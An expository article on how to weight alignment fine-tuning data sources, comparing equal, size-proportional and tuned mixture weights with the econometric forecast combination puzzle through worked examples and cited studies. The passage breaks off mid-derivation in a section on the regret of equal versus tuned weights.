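# Equal versus tuned weighting of alignment data sources, and the forecast combination puzzle

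## What does it mean to weight alignment data equally?

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, where it learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Its developers then fine-tune it on much smaller collections of examples so that it follows instructions, gives useful answers and refuses dangerous requests. These collections, called alignment data, include conversations with users, solved mathematics problems, programming tasks and prompts written to provoke harmful answers. A team that trains on all of them must decide how much each one counts. It can weight them equally or run experiments to look for better weights. Forecasters face a similar choice when they combine several predictions into one, and they have long found that a plain average often beats a combination with estimated weights. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle.

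### How fine-tuning uses examples

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on prompts paired with example responses. Each training step makes the model more likely to produce the example response. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) notes that trainers mask out the prompt so that the model learns to write responses rather than predict prompts.

Other methods learn from preference pairs: two responses to one prompt, with a label for the better one. People often find it easier to compare answers than to write ideal ones. A reward model is a model that learns from such pairs to give a response *y* to a prompt *x* a score *r(x, y)*. The usual assumption is that the probability of a judge preferring the chosen response $y_c$ to the rejected one $y_r$ depends only on the difference between their scores. The loss, the number that training tries to lower,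 is then

$$\ell_{\text{reward}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big),$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Developers can afterwards train the language model by reinforcement learning to produce responses that score well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, trains the language model on the pairs directly:

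$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r|x)}\right).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability of a response under the model being trained, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under a frozen copy made before the training, and β controls how far the model can move from that copy. The loss falls when the chosen response gains more probability, relative to the frozen copy, than the rejected one does. For weighting, what these methods share matters more than how they differ. Every example, whether a response or a pair, has a loss, and training lowers some average of those losses.

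Developers mix sources because each source mostly teaches its own skill. In *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents an open fine-tuning recipe, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues removed one group of data at a time from the SFT mixture of an 8-billion-parameter model. Without the safety data, the model's average score on safety tests fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while most other scores barely changed. Without the mathematics data, its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, fell from 76.2 to 64.1, while its safety score did not change. Lambert reports that by 2026 several developers were training a specialist model for each domain after a shared SFT stage, then training one final model to reproduce what the specialists do. Labs differ on whether to do this, and the shared stage still needs a mixture of sources.

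### Two meanings of "equal"

A source is one dataset, or one labelled group of examples, that a team mixes with others. Suppose there are *k* sources, and source *i* is a set $D_i$ of $n_i$ examples. The weighted multi-source loss is

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i \cdot \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{z \in D_i} \ell(\theta; z), \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

The inner part is the average loss on source *i*, and the $w_i$ are the mixture weights. Two settings could be called "equal". Equal-per-source weighting sets $w_i = 1/k$, so every source gets the same share whatever its size. Size-proportional weighting, or pooling, sets $w_i = n_i/N$, where *N* is the total number of examples. The $n_i$ then cancels and the loss becomes a plain average over all the examples. Every example counts equally, so large sources dominate.

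Researchers use "uniform" both for weighting every example equally and for weighting every source equally. *AutoMixAlign* (Corrado, Katz-Samuels et al., 2025), which presents a method for mixing preference datasets under DPO, uses "uniform weighting" to mean that every example counts once. But its "Standard Uniform" baseline draws from each of *k* datasets with probability 1/*k*, and its pooled baseline is called "Standard". *Upsample or Upweight?* (Li, Xu et al., 2024), a paper on multilingual training, uses "uniform" for sampling from the combined dataset and later for near-equal sampling across languages. Other papers use less ambiguous names. *SMART* (Renduchintala et al., 2024) calls the two rules "Examples Proportional Mixture" and "Equal Mixture", and *Olmix* (Chen, Murray et al., 2026) calls size-proportional weights the "natural distribution". To interpret a claim that a method "beats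 uniform", readers need to know whether the baseline weights examples or sources equally.

Pooling and equal-per-source weighting can produce very different training mixes. Suppose a team has 60,000 chat examples, 10,000 coding examples and 2,000 safety examples, and a training budget of 72,000 draws. With pooling, the model sees each example once. Equal-per-source weighting takes 24,000 draws from each source, which leaves at least 36,000 chat examples unused. On average, the model then sees a chat example 0.4 times, a coding example 2.4 times and a safety example 12 times.

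Temperature sampling allows weightings between these two by setting each share in proportion to $n_i^{1/\tau}$. At τ = 1 this is pooling, and as τ grows the shares approach 1/*k*. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, a survey by Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), lists multilingual models whose developers chose values of τ from 1.43 to 3.33. For the three sources above, τ = 2 gives the shares in the middle column below.

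| Source | Examples | Draws when pooled | Draws at τ = 2 | Draws with equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 60,000 | 60,000 (1×) | 45,260 (0.75×) | 24,000 (0.4×) |
| Code | 10,000 | 10,000 (1×) | 18,477 (1.8×) | 24,000 (2.4×) |
| Safety | 2,000 | 2,000 (1×) | 8,263 (4.1×) | 24,000 (12×) |

### Drawing more often, or counting more heavily

A team can apply a mixture weight in two ways. It can change how often it draws examples from a source, or it can leave the draws alone and multiply each example's loss by the weight. *DataFlex* (2026), a software framework for this kind of training, separates the two, applying the first when the sampler fills a batch and the second when it computes the gradient, the direction in which to change the model.

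In the example, a team could keep the pooled draws and multiply the losses by 0.4, 2.4 and 12. Each safety example would then appear once with a weight of 12, instead of appearing 12 times. Li, Xu and colleagues prove that loss weighting and sampling have the same loss and the same gradient if every step uses the whole dataset. Real training uses small random batches, where the two methods behave differently. With loss weighting, most batches contain few safety examples, but each one that appears has a weight of 12. If single-example gradients are about equally large in all three sources, their mean squared size after weighting is 4.9 times what it is under equal sampling. In a translation experiment, Li, Xu and colleagues measured a variance between batches of 2.25 for loss weighting and 0.62 for sampling. The model learned faster with sampling, but in one language pairing it also began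 to overfit the small Romanian dataset before it had finished training on the large one. Given enough steps, both methods reached the same validation loss. *Commute Your Domains* (2025) also treats the two as interchangeable in theory and reports that sampling works better in practice.

More recent work gives a reason to treat sampling shares and loss weights separately. In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that raising a source's sampling share both shows the model more of that data and gives the data more influence on training. Loss weights change only the influence. They pretrained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on general knowledge and mathematics text in a fixed ratio of 7 to 1, then repeated the run with double the weight on the mathematics loss. The score on GSM8K, a mathematics test, rose from 27.67 to 38.59, and the score on MMLU, a test of general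 knowledge, rose from 31.40 to 32.27. With one run per setting, the MMLU gain could be noise. The GSM8K gain is hard to attribute to chance, and the model had seen no extra mathematics. This was pretraining, so the effect sizes may not carry over to fine-tuning.

The best values of the two weights can also differ, because they depend on different properties of the data. *Sampling and Loss Weights in Multi-Domain Training* (Salmani, Worah and colleagues, 2025) shows this for linear regression. When all sources share one true relationship but differ in how noisy their labels are, the best loss weight is inversely proportional to the noise variance, so a source with twice the variance gets half the weight. The best sampling rate depends on the variance of the gradients, so a source whose examples resemble one another needs fewer draws. According to the paper, existing methods mostly use a single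 weight for each source and apply it through sampling. An "equal weights" baseline in the literature therefore usually means that sources are sampled equally.

### Equal shares of what, among what?

A team that weights its data sources equally must still choose the unit to equalise. In *ADAPT*, Kadasi, Upperwal and Singh (2025) fine-tuned small models on twenty types of task, and their "uniform" baseline gives each type the same number of tokens (words or pieces of words), not the same number of examples. In their data, translation has twenty times as many examples as summarisation but only 1.7 times as many tokens, because summarisation examples are longer. Two teams that both weight sources equally could therefore train on very different mixes of text if one counts examples and the other counts tokens.

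The same problem arises among the prompts within a preference dataset. Lambert describes the training of InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, for which people ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Four responses yield 6 pairs and nine yield 36, so if every pair counts equally, some prompts count six times as much as others. The developers divided each prompt's loss by its number of pairs, which is equal-per-source weighting with prompts as the sources.

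The other choice is what to count as a source. Suppose the team notices that its 60,000 chat examples consist of 30,000 factual questions and 30,000 writing requests, and enters them as two sources. The data are the same, so pooled training does not change. Equal-per-source weighting now gives each of four sources a quarter of the draws. Chat material goes from a third of the draws to half, and the safety set drops from 24,000 draws to 18,000, so each safety example appears nine times instead of twelve. Corrado and colleagues built an extreme case to show that sampling all tasks equally can leave one of them with too few draws. They combined 10,000 safety pairs with ten copies of a 250-pair coding set and treated each copy as a separate task. Safety made up 80 per cent of the pairs but received one eleventh of the draws, about 1,136 in a pass of 12,500.

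Lists of sources change like this in ordinary work. Chen, Murray and colleagues, who helped build the open Olmo models, say the developers repeatedly added, removed, revised and partitioned datasets. The researchers' own test sequence of five such updates ended with 64 groups. Any update that changes the number of groups would shift every equal share, including the shares of unchanged data.

Pooling avoids this problem but has another, because dataset sizes are also choices. *Tulu 3* used language models to generate roughly 220,000 mathematics examples and 35,000 coding examples, and cut down particularly large datasets by hand. The size of a synthetic dataset mostly depends on when its makers stopped generating examples, so there is no obvious reason it should be the right weight.

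### Tuned weights and their errors

Uniform sampling, weighting by dataset size and hand-made recipes remain widespread in SFT because they are simple and cheap, according to *Learning Task Mixtures from Task Affinities* (2025), which also blames them for brittle results. The alternative is tuned weights: mixture weights that a team chooses from data about how well the trained model performs. Chen, Miao and colleagues write the ideal as

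$$w^* = \arg\min_{w} \; L_{\text{val}}\big(\theta(w)\big),$$

where θ(*w*) is the model that results from training on mixture *w*, and $L_{\text{val}}$ is its loss on a validation set, a collection of examples that the team keeps out of training in order to compare models. Finding *w*\* exactly would take a full training run for every candidate mixture, so everyone approximates. A common scheme relies on proxy runs, which are smaller or shorter training runs that stand in for the full one. The team trains many small models on different mixtures, fits a formula that predicts performance from the weights, and picks the mixture with the best prediction. Adaptive methods such as *AutoMixAlign* skip the search and shift the weights during training, towards tasks on which the model still lags. Tuning does not get rid of untuned weights altogether, either. The score that Chen, Murray and colleagues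 optimise is a plain average over 52 tests, so the equal weights have moved from the training data to the exam.

Whatever the procedure, it returns an estimate ŵ and not *w*\* itself. Repeat it with new random seeds and a new validation set, and ŵ comes out different. Bias is the gap between the average of these estimates and *w*\*, variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average, and the mean squared error puts the two together:

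$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat w - w^*)^2\big] = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Suppose the best share for safety data is 0.20. A fixed share of one third has no variance because it doesn't depend on data, but its bias is 0.133, so its mean squared error is 0.018. An unbiased tuning procedure has a mean squared error of 0.010 if its estimates typically miss by 0.10, and 0.0225 if they typically miss by 0.15. Whether the fixed or the tuned share is closer to the best one therefore depends on how noisy the tuning is.

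Weights also affect variance through the number of examples in each source. Salmani and colleagues bound the squared gap between a weighted loss computed on finite data and the loss one cares about. The bound has a bias term, which vanishes when the weights match the importance of each source, and a variance term, to which each source contributes its squared weight divided by its number of examples. With equal shares, and losses that vary equally within each source, the 2,000 safety examples contribute thirty times as much variance as the 60,000 chat examples. The equal-share loss over all 72,000 examples is then about as noisy as a pooled average over 14,600. Giving a small source a large weight therefore makes the objective noisier, though a team may still want equal shares if it cares about safety as much as chat.

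Applied to training data, the forecasters' finding would mean that a model trained with an equal share of data from each source will usually perform as well as one trained with tuned weights, or better, because teams can estimate mixture weights only with error. This claim holds in a given setting if equal shares match or beat the tuned weights on tests that weren't used for tuning.

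## Why do simple averages of forecasts so often beat estimated weights?

In 1906 the statistician Francis Galton visited a competition to guess the weight of an ox and found that the average of 787 guesses was remarkably close to the true weight (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, *Forecast combinations*, 2022). According to Clements, in *Sir Clive W.J. Granger's Contributions to Forecasting* (2017), Barnard showed in 1963 that a simple average of two statistical forecasts of airline traffic had smaller errors than either forecast alone. Bates and Granger, in *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969), instead set the weights from each forecast's past errors, so that a more accurate forecast could count for more.

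Better theory did not reliably produce better forecasts. Newbold and Granger (1974) found that weighted averages did poorly when the weights depended on estimated correlations between the forecasts' errors. In a competition run by Spyros Makridakis, with 1,001 economic time series, a simple average did better than the only other combination method tested. In *Combining forecasts*, Clemen (1989) reviewed more than 200 publications, most of them from the twenty years after Bates and Granger, and observed that the simple average had been best or almost best in many studies. He left open why it works so well and when other methods do better.

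Stock and Watson (2004) named the puzzle in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*. They forecast economic growth from 1959 to 1999 with up to 73 predictors per country. Forecasts from single predictors were unstable and, on average, did worse than an autoregression, a model that predicts a series from its own past. Combinations often did better than the autoregression, and the most successful ones, like the mean, had weights that depended least on each forecast's recent performance. Stock and Watson found this hard to explain with a theory that assumes a stable environment. Wang and colleagues report that a simple equal-weight combination also did well in the later Makridakis competition M4, where it came third on yearly series.

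It is puzzling that simple averages so often beat estimated weights, because anyone choosing weights could choose equal ones. The best weights can therefore never do worse than the average, and finding them takes only a linear regression, which usually works well.

### The best weights and what they are worth

Suppose there are *m* forecasts of the same quantity, none of them biased, and the weights add up to one. The error of the combined forecast is then the weighted sum of the separate errors. Let Σ be the error covariance matrix, with each forecast's error variance on the diagonal and the covariances between errors elsewhere. The combined error has variance $w'\Sigma w$, and the task is to make this as small as possible while keeping $\mathbf{1}'w = 1$, where **1** is a column of ones. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives $\Sigma w = \lambda\mathbf{1}$, with λ a constant.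 In words, at the optimum every forecast's error has the same covariance with the combined error. If one forecast had a lower covariance than another, moving some weight to it would reduce the variance. Solving for *w* and rescaling gives

$$w^* = \frac{\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}}{\mathbf{1}'\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}}, \qquad V^* = \frac{1}{\mathbf{1}'\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}},$$

where V\* is the error variance under the best weights. For two forecasts A and B, the weight on A is

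$$w_A^* = \frac{\sigma_B^2 - \sigma_{AB}}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\sigma_{AB}}.$$

If forecasts A and B have error variances of 1 and 1.44, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the covariance is 0.5 × 1 × 1.2 = 0.6. The best weight on A is then 0.84/1.24, or about 0.68, which gives an error variance of 0.871. A plain average has an error variance of (1 + 1.44 + 1.2)/4 = 0.910, and A alone has 1. Plain averaging therefore gives most of the improvement over A alone, and choosing the best weights adds much less.

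For any other weight *w* on A, the error variance is

$$V(w) = 0.871 + 1.24\,(w - 0.677)^2.$$

The 1.24 is the variance of the difference between the two forecasts. This curve is flat near its lowest point, so small mistakes in the weight add little error, but the added error grows with the square of the mistake. An estimated weight on A beats the average only if it falls between 0.50 and 0.85.

### The cost of estimating the weights

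Forecasters have to estimate the error covariance matrix Σ from past errors. In *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Smith and Wallis (2009) attribute the puzzle to the error this estimation introduces in finite samples. Their clearest result covers two forecasts whose optimal weights are equal. In that case, the combination with estimated weights has a larger mean squared error than the simple average, by roughly the mean squared difference between the two combinations. This case favours averaging, because equal weights are already optimal and estimating the weights can only make the forecast worse.

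Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, give a rule that also covers cases where the best weights are unequal. With *m* forecasts and *T* past observations, there are *m* − 1 weights to estimate, and least squares raises the expected error variance by a fraction (*m* − 1)/*T*. Estimated weights therefore beat the average only if

$$\frac{V_{\text{avg}} - V^*}{V^*} > \frac{m-1}{T},$$

where $V_{\text{avg}}$ is the error variance of the average. This is the best case for regression, since it assumes unbiased forecasts and a covariance matrix that never changes. In the example the relative gain is 0.039/0.871, or 4.5 per cent, so the break-even point is 1/0.045, about 22 observations. For quarterly forecasts that means five and a half years of records. At this point the estimated weight typically misses the best one by 0.18, which is also the distance from 0.50 to 0.68.

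Breaking even takes more observations when the outcome is harder to predict. Part of every forecaster's error comes from events no one could have foreseen, and all the forecasts share this part. Adding a common shock of variance 1 to both forecasts' errors in the example leaves the best weights and the absolute gain of 0.039 unchanged. But V\* rises to 1.871, the relative gain falls to 2.1 per cent, and breaking even takes about 48 observations.

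Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle* (2016), come to the estimation problem from another direction. The textbook derivation treats the weights as fixed numbers, but estimated weights are random and usually come from the same data as the forecasts. If ŵ is the estimated weight on A, and ŵ and the two forecasts follow a joint normal distribution, the combined forecast has

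$$\text{bias} = \operatorname{cov}(\hat w,\, y_A - y_B),$$

$$\text{variance} = V(\mathbb{E}\hat w) + \operatorname{var}(\hat w)\operatorname{var}(y_A - y_B) + \operatorname{cov}(\hat w,\, y_A - y_B)^2.$$

So combining two unbiased forecasts can produce a biased one, and the combination is not guaranteed to beat the average or even the better of the original forecasts. In their simulations, however, the squared bias was negligible in every setting. The loss came from the extra variance, which is the same loss Elliott and Liao count. In the example, var(ŵ) is about 0.70/*T* and the variance of the difference is 1.24. Their product is 0.871/*T*, exactly the amount the (*m* − 1)/*T* rule adds.

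Claeskens and colleagues simulated short series in which each value depends on the previous two, and combined a forecast based on the last value with one based on the value before it. They estimated the weight from 30 observations and repeated this a million times for each setting. When the two forecasts were equally good, estimating the optimal weight usually raised the error variance by 3 to 4 per cent, close to the 1/30 that the rule predicts.

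Smith and Wallis also support the old advice to ignore the covariances and weight each forecast by the inverse of its own error variance. In the example, this gives A a weight of 0.59 instead of 0.68. The weight is wrong even with unlimited data, but its sampling variance is only about a quarter as large. The table gives approximate expected error variances if the errors are normal and independent over time.

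| Past observations | Plain average | Estimated, ignoring covariance | Estimated, full formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.910 | 0.902 | 0.958 |
| 22 | 0.910 | 0.890 | 0.911 |
| 50 | 0.910 | 0.885 | 0.888 |
| 100 | 0.910 | 0.883 | 0.880 |

With 10 observations, the full formula does clearly worse than the average, while the cruder formula does slightly better. The full formula overtakes the cruder one only somewhere between 50 and 100 observations. Much of the evidence against estimated weights is therefore evidence against estimating too many quantities at once.

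### Why there is often little to gain

Estimation error can explain the puzzle only if the possible gains from tuning the weights are small, since a large enough gain would outweigh the noise. Elliott and Liao therefore examined how much real forecasters differ, using real GDP forecasts from 1968 to 2019 in the quarterly U.S. Survey of Professional Forecasters. After removing an estimate of the shocks common to all forecasters, they found that every pair had positively correlated errors, usually strongly correlated, and that most pairs had similar error variances. Professional forecasters read much the same information, and those who make wild predictions don't stay in the sample for long. The simple average is exactly optimal when all the error variances are equal and all the correlations are the same.

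They then formed every group of three forecasters who had predicted more than 40 of the same quarters, which gave 6,648 triplets. The estimated weights always did better than the simple average on the data used for estimation, because they were fitted to it. Out of sample, the average did better in about half the triplets.

That is a draw, a weaker result than the puzzle's reputation suggests. Counting wins also leaves out their size, and the results varied widely between triplets. The triplets are not independent evidence, because the same forecasters appear in many of them. Still, a forecaster has little reason to go to the effort of running a regression that wins half the time without knowing when it will win.

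To see whether their explanation holds more generally, Elliott and Liao drew random correlation matrices, keeping the variances equal and ruling out negative correlations and negative optimal weights. In the great majority of draws, averaging was less than 5 per cent worse than using the best weights. With seven forecasts and 100 observations, estimating weights by regression is worthwhile only if the possible gain exceeds 6 per cent, and almost no draw had a gain that large. Even with 200 observations, the gain was too small to justify regression in about 90 per cent of the draws. The random matrices are not a sample of real forecasters, but Elliott and Liao based the restrictions on the survey data.

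They also worked out that, under the same restrictions, averaging does worst when some of the forecasts have unrelated errors and the others are near-copies of one another. A plain average then gives the copies far too much weight, much as equal shares did when Corrado and colleagues entered one coding dataset as ten separate tasks. The best weighting in this case is to drop the copies and average the rest. So within these limits, the largest gains come from choosing which forecasts to include and require no fine adjustment of the weights.

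Elliott and Liao turned this into a method that searches for the subset of forecasts whose average was most accurate on past data. The table shows its mean squared errors in four of their simulated settings, with seven forecasts and 100 past observations. Unpredictable noise built into the simulations accounts for 1.0 of each error.

| Setting | Best possible | Plain average | Regression weights | Drop, then average | Gain available over the average |
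|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated forecasts, five near-copies | 1.500 | 1.714 | 1.596 | 1.528 | 14.3% |
| Six unrelated forecasts, one superfluous | 1.167 | 1.184 | 1.242 | 1.232 | 1.5% |
| Random correlations, no negative optimal weights | 1.404 | 1.427 | 1.495 | 1.464 | 1.6% |
| Random correlations, negative optimal weights allowed | 1.313 | 1.469 | 1.398 | 1.465 | 11.9% |

The 6 per cent threshold correctly separates the settings where regression beats the average from those where it does worse. In the second row, dropping one forecast is optimal, but searching for the one to drop does worse than keeping them all, because finding the superfluous forecast also takes data and removing it gains only 1.5 per cent. Dropping forecasts helps when there are many near-duplicates, which an analyst might well notice without any statistics.

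### When the past is a poor guide

The (*m* − 1)/*T* rule assumes that the best weights don't change over time. Stock and Watson suspected that they do, and an example from Bates and Granger's paper shows how much harm this can cause. It compares two forecasts of an index of gas, electricity and water output from 1950 to 1965. One is a straight line, which assumes that output grows by the same amount each year, and the other assumes that it grows by the same percentage. Clements reprints the yearly errors. Over the whole period, the best fixed weight on the straight line is 0.16, which gives a sum of squared errors of 78.8, compared with 84.4 for the percentage-growth forecast alone and 263.3 for the straight line alone.

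A forecaster at the end of 1961 would have reached a very different conclusion. The percentage-growth forecast had mostly been too high until then, and the errors to date give a best weight on the straight line of about 0.76. Output then accelerated. Over the next four years, the sum of squared errors is about 143 with that weight, about 76 with a plain average, and about 12 with the percentage-growth forecast alone. Averaging did much better than the estimated weight here, but only because it put less weight on the straight line, which turned out to be the less accurate forecast.

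Hendry and Clements argue in *Pooling of Forecasts* (2002) that when the process being forecast is subject to sudden shifts, a forecast that used to add nothing to its rivals may later become the best of them, so averaging all the forecasts can be sensible. One remedy is to estimate weights from recent data only, but this reduces the sample size, *T*. In *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015), Qian, Rolling and colleagues simulated a series of 150 observations whose dynamics changed twice, and combined six forecasts. Regression weights estimated from the full history did 2.6 per cent worse than the simple average. When estimated from only the latest 20 observations, they did 64 per cent worse, although that figure is very imprecise. The short window helped two less ambitious methods. Weights that ignore covariances went from 0.5 per cent worse than the average to 2 per cent better. AFTER,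 a method that aims only to match the best single forecast, went from 4.7 per cent worse to 4.8 per cent better.

Instability therefore explains some cases where simple averages beat estimated weights, because it hurts methods that need long records. But it is not a general argument for averaging, since a method that can learn from short records may benefit from instability.

Persistent errors are a related problem. If a forecast has been too low for several quarters, it will probably be too low again, and weights alone are a clumsy way to correct this. In the output example, Clements corrected the percentage-growth forecast each year by its average past error. This reduced its sum of squared errors to 77.0, slightly below that of the best combination of the uncorrected forecasts, which could only be chosen with hindsight. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) applies a similar idea to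 the combined forecast. On data from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, correcting for persistent errors made poorly performing optimal-weight combinations competitive. Some of the error that seems to come from bad weighting may therefore be persistent error that was not corrected.

### Unsuitable methods and screened forecasts

Qian and colleagues accept that estimation error matters, but they think the literature has drawn too broad a lesson from it. Researchers often compare the average with a method unsuited to the situation. Sometimes one forecast is about as good as any combination, and the sensible aim is to find it. At other times the forecasts contain different information, and a combination can beat all of them. Aiming for the best combination requires more data than aiming for the best single forecast. With *K* forecasts and a long record of *T* periods, the unavoidable extra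 error is of order *K* log(1 + *T*/*K*)/*T* when aiming for the best combination and only log(*K*)/*T* when aiming for the best single forecast.

Their simulations produced the puzzle in both situations. When one forecast came from the true model and the other was just a historical mean, regression did worse than the average if the signal was weak, while AFTER did about as well as the average or better. When each forecast used a different half of the relevant information, AFTER did worse than the average because it is designed to find the single best forecast. Regression beat the average in that case if the signal was strong. An analyst who tried only one of these methods could have wrongly concluded that sophisticated weighting fails in general.

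They also tested the methods on the Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1968 to 1990, with 13 or 14 forecasters per variable. The table gives mean squared errors relative to the plain average. The two numbers in each pair come from different ways of filling in missing forecasts.

| Variable | Regression | Ignoring covariances | AFTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 1.88 / 2.17 | 0.95 / 0.98 | 0.90 / 0.95 |
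| Real GDP growth | 1.64 / 1.83 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.11 / 1.13 |
| Unemployment | 1.79 / 1.69 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.98 / 0.97 |

Regression performed poorly in every case, which is unsurprising because it had only about 22 observations, the first quarter of the sample, to estimate initial weights for 13 or 14 forecasts. With so few observations, the rule implies an initial loss from estimation of around 60 per cent. The weights that ignore covariances never did worse than the average. AFTER beat the average by 5 to 10 per cent on inflation but did 11 to 13 per cent worse on growth.

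Qian and colleagues give another reason to doubt that averaging is generally superior, which is that someone has usually screened the forecasts beforehand. Researchers discard poor models, and professional forecasters discard their own bad attempts before they answer a survey. The remaining forecasts are similar and competent, so equal weights are nearly right. To test this, they built regression models from 20 variables, of which only seven mattered, and varied the fraction of top models they kept. In one setting, AFTER and the average performed almost equally with the top 10 per cent of models, but AFTER's error was 5.5 per cent lower with the top 80 per cent. In a separate simulation, adding a useless or duplicate forecast made the average worse but barely affected AFTER.

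This objection has some merit. Discarding a forecast gives it a weight of zero, so screening does part of the weighting before the average is taken, often using data or expertise not counted in the comparison. This explains why averaging does well in published studies without implying that it would do well on unscreened forecasts. However, regression did worse than the average at every level of screening, so screening cannot explain why regression failed. Qian and colleagues add that researchers may be more likely to mention the average when it wins. This is plausible, but they do not estimate how often it happens.

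### Tests that cannot tell the difference

In *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) attribute the puzzle to how forecasters build and compare combinations. Forecasters usually fit each model separately, then hold the fitted models fixed while estimating the weights. The equal-weight and estimated-weight combinations therefore use the same fitted models, and the noise from these models can swamp the difference that the weights make. The standard test then has little power to detect a real difference.

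They demonstrated this with simulated data. When the best weight was 0.25, the test comparing the estimated combination with an equal-weight one detected the advantage of the estimated weights less than half the time at every sample size below 1,000, even though the equal weight was far from the best. In economics, where a record of 100 quarters is long, a finding of "no significant improvement over the average" therefore carries little information.

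Their remedy is to estimate the models and the weights together, so that each model can adjust to its role in the combination. They report that this removes the puzzle in an example with daily returns on the S&P 500 share index. The method requires access to the models, so it cannot be applied to surveys of professional forecasters. The argument also explains only part of the evidence. Low power can make a better combination look no better than the average, but it does not explain why the error of a regression was 64 to 117 per cent larger in the survey data of Qian and colleagues.

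These explanations are more compatible than the papers' titles suggest. In the usual case, the forecasts are similar and have short track records, so the best weights would improve little on equal ones, and the error in estimating them outweighs that gain. Weights fitted to past data also become less useful as conditions change, and screening forecasts before estimating weights makes the remaining ones more similar. Because the tests have low power, finding no significant difference between the two methods is only weak evidence that they perform equally well.

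### Where estimated weights win

Estimated weights beat the average most clearly when the forecasts differ in quality. In the simulations of Claeskens and colleagues, when one forecast was much better than the other, optimal weights estimated from 30 observations reduced the error variance from 2.71 to 2.28, about 16 per cent. Smaller differences were not enough. These optimal weights clearly beat the average in only five of the 13 settings in which the forecasts differed in quality. Weights that ignore the covariance did so in ten, usually by a small margin.

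Large gains are also possible when one of the best weights is negative. The worse of two forecasts gets a negative weight when the correlation between their errors exceeds the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger, which is 1/1.2, or 0.83, in the worked example. Raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.9 changes the best weights to 1.29 on A and −0.29 on B. B is now useful mainly as a measure of the error the two forecasts share, and subtracting some of B cancels part of that error. The gain over the average rises from 4.5 to 17.7 per cent, and break-even falls from 22 observations to about six, though the rule is only rough with so few observations. Elliott and Liao saw the same effect. When they allowed negative optimal weights, regression went from doing worse than the average to doing better. Shares of training data cannot be negative, so a data mixture cannot gain in this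 way. Negatively correlated errors also offer large gains, but none of the pairs in Elliott and Liao's survey data had them.

Long and stable records help because the gain needed to justify estimating weights has *T*, the number of observations, in its denominator. For seven forecasts, that gain is 12 per cent with 50 observations but only 0.6 per cent with 1,000.

A forecaster who cannot tell which case applies can include the average among the forecasts to be combined. Qian and colleagues applied a second round of AFTER, which shifts weight towards whichever forecast has been most accurate, to three combined forecasts (the average, the regression and AFTER). On the survey data, this kept the whole 5–10 per cent gain on inflation and cut the loss on GDP growth from 11–13 per cent to 1–3 per cent. They conclude that the puzzle largely disappears once methods are sophisticated enough to include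 the average as an option. On their own data, though, this approach improved substantially on a plain average for only one variable in three.

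## When does error in estimating data weights outweigh the gain from them?

When tuning is noisy, the tuned weights can end up further from the best mixture than equal weights would be. A simple approximation expresses both errors as extra loss in the trained model, so they can be compared directly.

### The regret of equal and tuned weights

Let $L(w)$ be the expected validation loss of a model trained on mixture *w*, with its lowest value $L^*$ at the best weights $w^*$. Close to this minimum, the loss is approximately quadratic:

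$$L(w) \approx L^* + \tfrac{1}{2}(w-w^*)^\top H\,(w-w^*).$$

*H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, or its curvature, which is large if the loss rises steeply as the weights move away from the best ones. There is no linear term because the slope is zero at the minimum. The regret of a set of weights is their loss minus $L^*$.

Equal weights *u* always miss the best weights by the same vector, $d = w^* - u$. If tuned weights ŵ are right on average and have covariance matrix *V*, then

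$$R_{\text{equal}} = \tfrac{1}{2}d^\top H d, \qquad \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{tuned}}] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat w-w^*)^\top H(\hat w-w^*)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{tr}(HV),$$

where tr stands for the sum of the diagonal entries. Tuning pays on average if tr(*HV*) is smaller than $d^\top H d$.

The same comparison works for any fixed default. Replacing *u* with size-proportional shares changes only *d*. Estimation error therefore favors fixed weights in general, without favoring equal-per-source weighting over pooling.

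The approximation assumes that the best mixture includes every source, which may not be true. In experiments on web text divided into 24 topics, Chen, Murray and colleagues got better results when some proxy runs left out whole topics, perhaps because the best mixture leaves some out too. At such a mixture, the slope of performance with respect to the weights need not be zero. When it isn't, including a useless source by default hurts performance roughly in proportion to that source's share rather than the square of its share, so equal weighting can do more harm than the quadratic formula suggests.

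### An example with two sources

Suppose a team mixes sources A and B, and *w* is the share of A. If the curvature *h* is 0.4 and the best *w* is 0.6, equal shares have a regret of ½ × 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.5)² = 0.002.

The team knows *h* but not the best share. It trains one model at *w* = 0.3 and another at *w* = 0.7, and measures their losses, each with a random error of standard deviation τ (no relation to the sampling temperature). On a quadratic curve, the difference between the two losses depends linearly on the best share, which gives the estimate

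$$\hat w = 0.5 + \frac{y_{0.3} - y_{0.7}}{0.4\,h}.$$

Without noise the losses differ by 0.016, and the formula returns 0.6. With noise, the variance of ŵ is $2\tau^2/(0.4h)^2$, so the expected regret is

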